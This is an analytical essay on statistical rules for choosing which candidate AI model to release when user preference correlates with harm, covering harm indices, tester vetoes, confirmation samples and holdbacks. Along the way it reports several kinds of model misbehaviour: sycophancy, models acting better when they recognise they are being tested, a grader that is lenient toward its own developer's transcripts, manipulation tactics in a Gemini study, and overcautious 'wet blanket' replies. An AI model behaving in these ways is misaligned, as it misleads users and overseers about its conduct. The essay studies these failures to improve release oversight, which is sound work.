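With ten candidates, a correlation of 0.5 between preference and harm, and a perfect metric, the top-score rule raises expected harm by 0.77 standard deviations. The other three rules need to reduce that increase without giving up too much of what users like.

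### Working out the index

Measure preference (P) and the result of a harm test (M) in standard deviations from the average candidate. The company releases the candidate with the highest value of

index = P − w × M

where w is the weight on harm. Let r be the correlation between measured and true harm, and suppose that the test's error has nothing to do with preference. The correlation between P and M is then 0.5 × r, and the winner of K candidates has

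expected harm = m(K) × (0.5 − w × r) ÷ s

expected preference = m(K) × (1 − 0.5 × w × r) ÷ s

where s = √(1 + w² − w × r) is the standard deviation of the index. The expected rise in harm disappears when w = 0.5 ÷ r.

If the test correlates 0.6 with true harm, the required weight is 0.83, and the company keeps about 69% of the preference gain from the top-score rule. If the test correlates only 0.2, the weight is 2.5 and the company keeps about 29%. Even with a perfect harm test, the company would keep only 87%, because some of what users like is tied to the harm.

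The next table compares the rules that use only scores. The pass mark rejects the five candidates with the worst test results. All figures are in standard deviations.

| Rule | Harm, r = 0.6 | Preference, r = 0.6 | Harm, r = 0.2 | Preference, r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top score | +0.77 | +1.54 | +0.77 | +1.54 |
| Pass mark, then preference | +0.02 | +0.91 | +0.42 | +1.09 |
| Index with w = 0.5 ÷ r | 0 | +1.06 | 0 | +0.44 |
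| Lowest measured harm | −0.92 | −0.46 | −0.31 | −0.15 |

With the better test, the pass mark removes nearly all of the rise in harm but gives up more preference than the index does. The pass mark treats a candidate just inside the limit the same as one far below it, so choosing by preference still selects for harm among the candidates that pass. Slingshot AI's rule for choosing prompts has this weakness, but it is simple and hard to dispute, which matters a lot when a team wants to launch.

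The index has a different weakness, because enough popularity can outweigh any amount of harm. At a weight of 0.83, a candidate that users like 3 standard deviations more than its rival can win even if it scores 3.5 standard deviations worse on the harm test. That may be tolerable for mild flattery, but not for encouraging suicide. A sensible company would probably set firm limits for the most serious harms and use an index for common, milder ones.

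An index that penalises only flattery can also favour a model with the opposite fault, so it needs a term for each fault. When Anthropic reduced sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5, it also recorded a slight increase in "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising.

### When the harm test is weak

The weight depends on two correlations that the company can only estimate. If the company believes its test correlates 0.6 with true harm but the real correlation is 0.2, a weight of 0.83 leaves harm 0.42 standard deviations above average, more than half of the original rise.

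A larger weight is also not always the right response to a weak test. Suppose a company will accept some rise in harm, and counts one standard deviation of harm as cancelling one of preference. The weight that maximises preference minus harm is 0.76 for the better test but only 0.29 for the weaker one, because a weak test gives little reason to reject any candidate. With the weaker test, even the best weight leaves a rise in harm of 0.67 standard deviations, while keeping 96% of the preference gain.

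How to improve the test depends on why it is weak. If candidates endorse bad plans in 20% of conversations on average, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points across candidates, a test of about 56 conversations per candidate correlates 0.6 with the true rate. Using about 430 conversations would raise the correlation to 0.9 and the retained share of the preference gain to 83%, at very little cost. Noise alone would lower the correlation to 0.2 only if each candidate were tested on about four conversations, and no serious company tests so few. When a large test correlates weakly with harm, it is probably measuring the wrong thing, and adding more of the same conversations won't help.

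Google DeepMind's studies of manipulation show how easily this can happen. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave an opinion on a policy, an investment or a food supplement. About a third then read one-sided cards, and the rest talked to a model with a hidden goal. In one version, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt, and in the other they gave it the goal without telling it to manipulate anyone. Afterwards they measured whether participants had changed their minds and whether they would commit some of their bonus money.

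In the policy conversations, manipulative tactics appeared in 30.3% of responses when the model had instructions to use them and 8.8% when it didn't. Yet the model was often about as good at changing what people believed or did without the instructions as with them. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success, and disparaging other groups with more, though the researchers did not correct these correlations for multiple comparisons. Still, counting manipulative tactics could be a poor way for a company to rank candidate models by how well they change people's minds. Counting tactics remains reasonable if the company objects to manipulation whether or not it works, as Akbulut and colleagues do.

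Results also differed between subjects and countries. Of 24 comparisons between India and one of the other two countries, 22 showed a significant difference. A harm test that predicts well for American users may therefore predict badly for Indian ones.

A harm test can also favour candidates that recognise they are being tested and behave better than usual. The pseudonymous writer cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that awareness of being tested appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. As cheema notes, Anthropic says little about how this changed the model's behaviour, so outsiders can't correct for it.

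Automated graders can be biased as well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 grades transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude wrote them. If a grader is similarly lenient towards candidates with a pleasant manner, the test's error is no longer independent of preference, and the test will understate harm most for the candidates that users are most likely to choose.

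### Why the safest-looking candidate needs another test

Choosing the candidate with the lowest measured harm is also subject to a winner's curse. In the example with 56 conversations per candidate, the safest-looking of ten will have a measured bad-plan rate of about 9.7% on average, but a true rate averaging 16.3%. It is still safer than a typical candidate, but the true difference is only about a third of the measured one.

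The index causes a subtler version of the same mistake. At a weight of 0.83, the winner's true rate averages 20%, the same as a random candidate's. But the index favours candidates that did well in the harm test by chance, so the winner's measured rate averages 15%. A company that published this figure would report a five-point improvement that doesn't exist.

The remedy is a confirmation sample, a set of new conversations used only after the company has chosen a model. With 1,000 conversations, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points. The conversations should also cover new situations, since engineers may have tuned the model to the old ones.

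The company has to decide in advance what to do if the winner fails. If it gives the runner-up the same test, then the third candidate, and so on, it is selecting again and should use a stricter significance level for each attempt. More of the sound models will then fail too.

### Giving expert testers a veto

A pass mark or an index can cover only harms that the company already knows how to measure. People who talk to a model at length may notice other problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's testers felt that the new GPT-4o was slightly off, but the company released it because users liked it.

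The good A/B result was a weaker reason to overrule the testers than it looked, because a model becomes the finalist by scoring well with users. A good result is therefore almost guaranteed whether the model is sound or faulty, and is little evidence of whether the testers are right. If managers can override a veto because users like the model, they can override it for almost any finalist.

Suppose that 30 of every 100 top-scoring candidates have a serious fault that no metric records. Testers block 60% of the faulty candidates and, by mistake, 10% of the sound ones, which comes to 18 faulty and 7 sound. Of the 75 that the company releases, 12 are faulty, so the share with a serious fault falls from 30% to 16%.

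A faulty model can get past the veto if engineers keep resubmitting slightly altered versions that still have the fault. If testers judge each version independently, with a 60% chance of objecting each time, at least one of three versions will pass 78% of the time. The company can reduce this risk by showing testers their earlier objections and asking whether the fault has gone. It should also record their judgement before showing them the user results, because they might otherwise drop an objection after seeing that users liked the model.

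Testers can be wrong for less obvious reasons. They may dislike a new style because they are used to the old one, or enjoy flattery as much as anyone else. They also work for the company and know about its growth targets. A few days of conversation may be too short to reveal harms that unfold over weeks.

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to block launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals, "even when metrics like A/B ...". It said it would formally consider hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release, and would add sycophancy tests to its deployment process. This is close to an expert veto, but in making the promise OpenAI didn't specify who can exercise the veto, how strong an impression has to be to justify one, or whether a senior manager can overrule it.

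### Fixing the rules before the results arrive

A limit on harm is much less useful if the company sets it after seeing the scores, because a team that wants to launch can nearly always find a margin that its favourite candidate meets. Before a non-inferiority test begins, the company should therefore write down the margin, the size of the test and what happens if the candidate fails. Stating the margin as a number of people helps, because "10% worse" can sound modest even when it means tens of thousands of extra cases.

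The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, makes a related complaint about how Anthropic judges catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons. He says Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then makes a judgement call about whether the model has crossed a threshold. He thinks most of these judgements are good, but wants to know what higher number would have changed the answer. Anthropic could reply that no single number captures such a risk, and that a fixed threshold encourages engineers to aim just below it. Both the complaint and this reply seem right, and a company could address both by publishing a few results that would certainly block a release and leaving the rest to judgement.

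Developers should also compare each candidate with a fixed old version, because comparing only with the latest release allows harm to accumulate. This long-term comparison is hard to make from published results. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI mainly compares the model with the previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, and warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable because its policies, graders and datasets change. These updates are often improvements, but they prevent outsiders from adding up the differences between models over several releases. Outsiders could do so if OpenAI ran one old model on every new version of the test.

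The choice of test conversations can also favour the new model. OpenAI built its challenging safety tests around cases in which its existing models weren't yet responding ideally. Suppose the old and new models each fail in 1% of conversations, and their failures are unrelated. On a test made entirely of the old model's repeatable failures, the old model fails every time and the new one fails 1% of the time, although neither is safer. In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz raises this point about OpenAI's hallucination test, which uses conversations that users flagged as containing errors. Such tests work well for checking that old faults are gone. To compare two models, the company also needs randomly sampled conversations, or difficult ones that it chose without looking at either model's answers.

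Finally, the company should test the model with the system prompt and safeguards it will release. When a model shows a fault, the company may change the system prompt instead of rejecting the model, as Anthropic did when Claude Fable 5 regressed in handling suicide and self-harm. Adding instructions or safeguards doesn't always help. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 with its safeguards measured slightly less aligned than the model alone, because the safeguards pass some requests to other models, which sometimes answer requests that Fable 5.1 would have refused.

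### Testing possible harms on people

An A/B test of a candidate with an undiscovered fault exposes some users to that fault, but releasing the candidate without a test exposes more. If a new version raises the weekly rate of possible psychosis or mania by 10%, a test on 1% of 800 million users leads to about 560 extra cases a week, while a full release leads to 56,000.

This argument works only if the result can change the company's decision and the company is unsure what the result will be. A company that would release the model anyway has harmed those 560 people for nothing. Once offline tests have shown that a model encourages delusions, there is no good reason to confirm this by testing the model on the public.

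Oversampling vulnerable people makes a test smaller but doesn't reduce the total harm it causes. Suppose all cases occur among 5% of users. A test that recruits only from this group can detect a doubling in the rate of cases with about 1,600 people per arm instead of 34,000, but the people it leaves out were never at risk. A new version that doubles the rate would cause about 23 extra cases in either design, because a test needs roughly that many to tell a doubling from chance.

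A better first step is to oversample vulnerable contexts, using difficult conversations donated by consenting users or written by clinicians. The company can test every candidate on these conversations without involving live users. It must then weight the results by how common each context is. Suppose a model responds badly in 4% of vulnerable conversations and 0.2% of others. If vulnerable conversations make up 5% of the total, the model's overall rate of bad responses is 0.39%, but an unweighted test split evenly between the two kinds would show 2.1%.

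For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran extended conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm in which simulated users reacted to what the model wrote. Such tests can reveal problems that develop only over many exchanges, without harming real users. However, when Akbulut and colleagues replaced human participants with synthetic ones, the model used manipulative tactics more often, probably because the synthetic participants behaved differently. Candidates might still rank in the same order with simulated users as with real ones, even if the rates of harmful behavior differ, but a company would have to check this for each kind of harm.

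If real vulnerable people must take part, they should know what the test is about, be able to leave, and have clinicians who can step in early. The rule for stopping the test should be set before it starts. Akbulut and colleagues had approval from an internal ethics board chaired by independent academics. They used invented funds and supplements, and afterwards explained the deception to participants, who had to pass a quiz to show they understood. The researchers thought it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment, so their results don't measure how much harm a manipulative model would do in real life.

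OpenAI has proposed an opt-in "alpha" phase for some updates, in which interested users try a model before launch. These volunteers probably know more about chatbots than most people and may be harder to mislead. Randomly assigning them to the old or new version would still give a fair comparison among volunteers, but the effect might be larger or smaller in other users. Testing could also affect people who haven't agreed to it, such as a volunteer's partner if the chatbot takes sides in the couple's quarrel.

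### Keeping some users on the old version

A holdback is a random group of users who stay on the old version after everyone else gets the new one. The company can keep comparing the two groups for months, which lets it measure harms that take that long to appear. When hundreds of millions of people use the new version, nearly all of the statistical noise in the comparison comes from the smaller group, so a holdback of about 1.1 million users is enough to detect a 10% rise in possible psychosis or mania. Two groups of equal size would need 2.4 million users each.

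The holdback group has to be chosen at random. The 0.1% of users who were still choosing GPT-4o each day before its retirement could not have served as one, since they kept the old model because they liked it. The group also has to stay on the same version. If engineers update that version every few weeks, or move the group to the latest release, they get only a series of short comparisons. Keeping one group on a fixed version for a year and another on the previous release would measure both the accumulated change and the effect of the latest release, but it would require running more old models.

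Holdbacks raise an ethical problem when the new version is safer. OpenAI's October 2025 update to GPT-5 did far better in challenging mental-health conversations than the August version, so leaving a random million people on the August version for six months would have been hard to justify. A holdback is reasonable when the company doesn't know which version is better for people, and it should end early once the company finds out.

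Even a well-run holdback reveals a harm only after most users have been exposed to it. It helps prevent further damage if the company can still withdraw the release, and it helps show which early measurements would have predicted the problem.

### The cost of blocking a good model

Stricter rules sometimes block models that would have helped people. In the example of the expert veto, testers wrongly stop 7 sound candidates out of every 100. When they object, the candidate is faulty 72% of the time. Blocking it is worthwhile if releasing a faulty model does at least 0.39 times as much damage as losing a sound one, since 0.72 × 0.39 is about 0.28, the chance that the blocked candidate is sound. A fault as serious as the one in GPT-4o easily meets that condition.

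Blocking the best-liked candidate often loses little, because the runner-up is usually close behind. With ten candidates, the average gap between the two is 0.54 standard deviations. If the standard deviation of true return rates across candidates is 0.1 percentage points, releasing the runner-up instead lowers the return rate by about 0.05 percentage points. But the runner-up may have the same fault, especially if it came from the same training recipe. In that case, the company has to keep the old version or train again.

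Delaying a new model can itself cause harm. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's challenging test conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. Blocking Astra over an unrelated fault would have kept users on a model that did worse in those conversations. With dozens of measurements, nearly every new model will be worse on something, so a rule that forbids any measured regression is impractical. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports improvement in long conversations about biological weapons but regressions in ones about surveillance and influence operations.

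### What companies test and what decides a release

Tests for harm to ordinary users have become much more common since April 2025. In October 2025, OpenAI created test sets for emotional reliance and mental health, and by the GPT-6 Astra release it was testing both with simulated users. Anthropic evaluates how Claude handles suicide and self-harm, and separately tests for sycophancy.

Most of the published results come from offline tests, as OpenAI says of its system cards in general. These tests measure the model's behaviour, which is only part of what matters. For example, OpenAI uses simulated conversations about mental health to measure the share of messages that comply with its policies. Mowshowitz criticised the equivalent tests for GPT-5.5 because a reply can comply with the policy without helping the user. A selection rule based on such tests would remove prohibited replies, but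 might not distinguish a useful answer from an evasive one.

Companies are most open about how they decide on a release when the danger is catastrophic. Anthropic says it decided to release Claude Sonnet 4.6 with one of the sets of safeguards required by its Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers the most serious risks, such as biological weapons. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview documents a model that Anthropic kept from general release because of the model's capabilities. OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra had reached its "Critical" level of cyber capability, which required stronger safeguards even for internal use. OpenAI also introduced alignment evaluations that a model must pass before staff can use it widely as a coding agent.

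For harms such as sycophancy, the public can more easily find out which tests developers run than how the results affect release decisions. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 although the underlying model responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models and did slightly worse than Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour. But it did better than some earlier models on other measures. Anthropic says that outside testers' findings contribute to its launch decisions, but not how much. Google DeepMind used its manipulation studies in the model card for Gemini 3 Pro, but Akbulut and colleagues don't give a score at which a model would fail.

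Slingshot AI is still unusual in having published a complete selection rule. None of the largest developers appears to have said how much measured harm it would accept in exchange for a gain in user preference, or how often testers have blocked a model that users liked.
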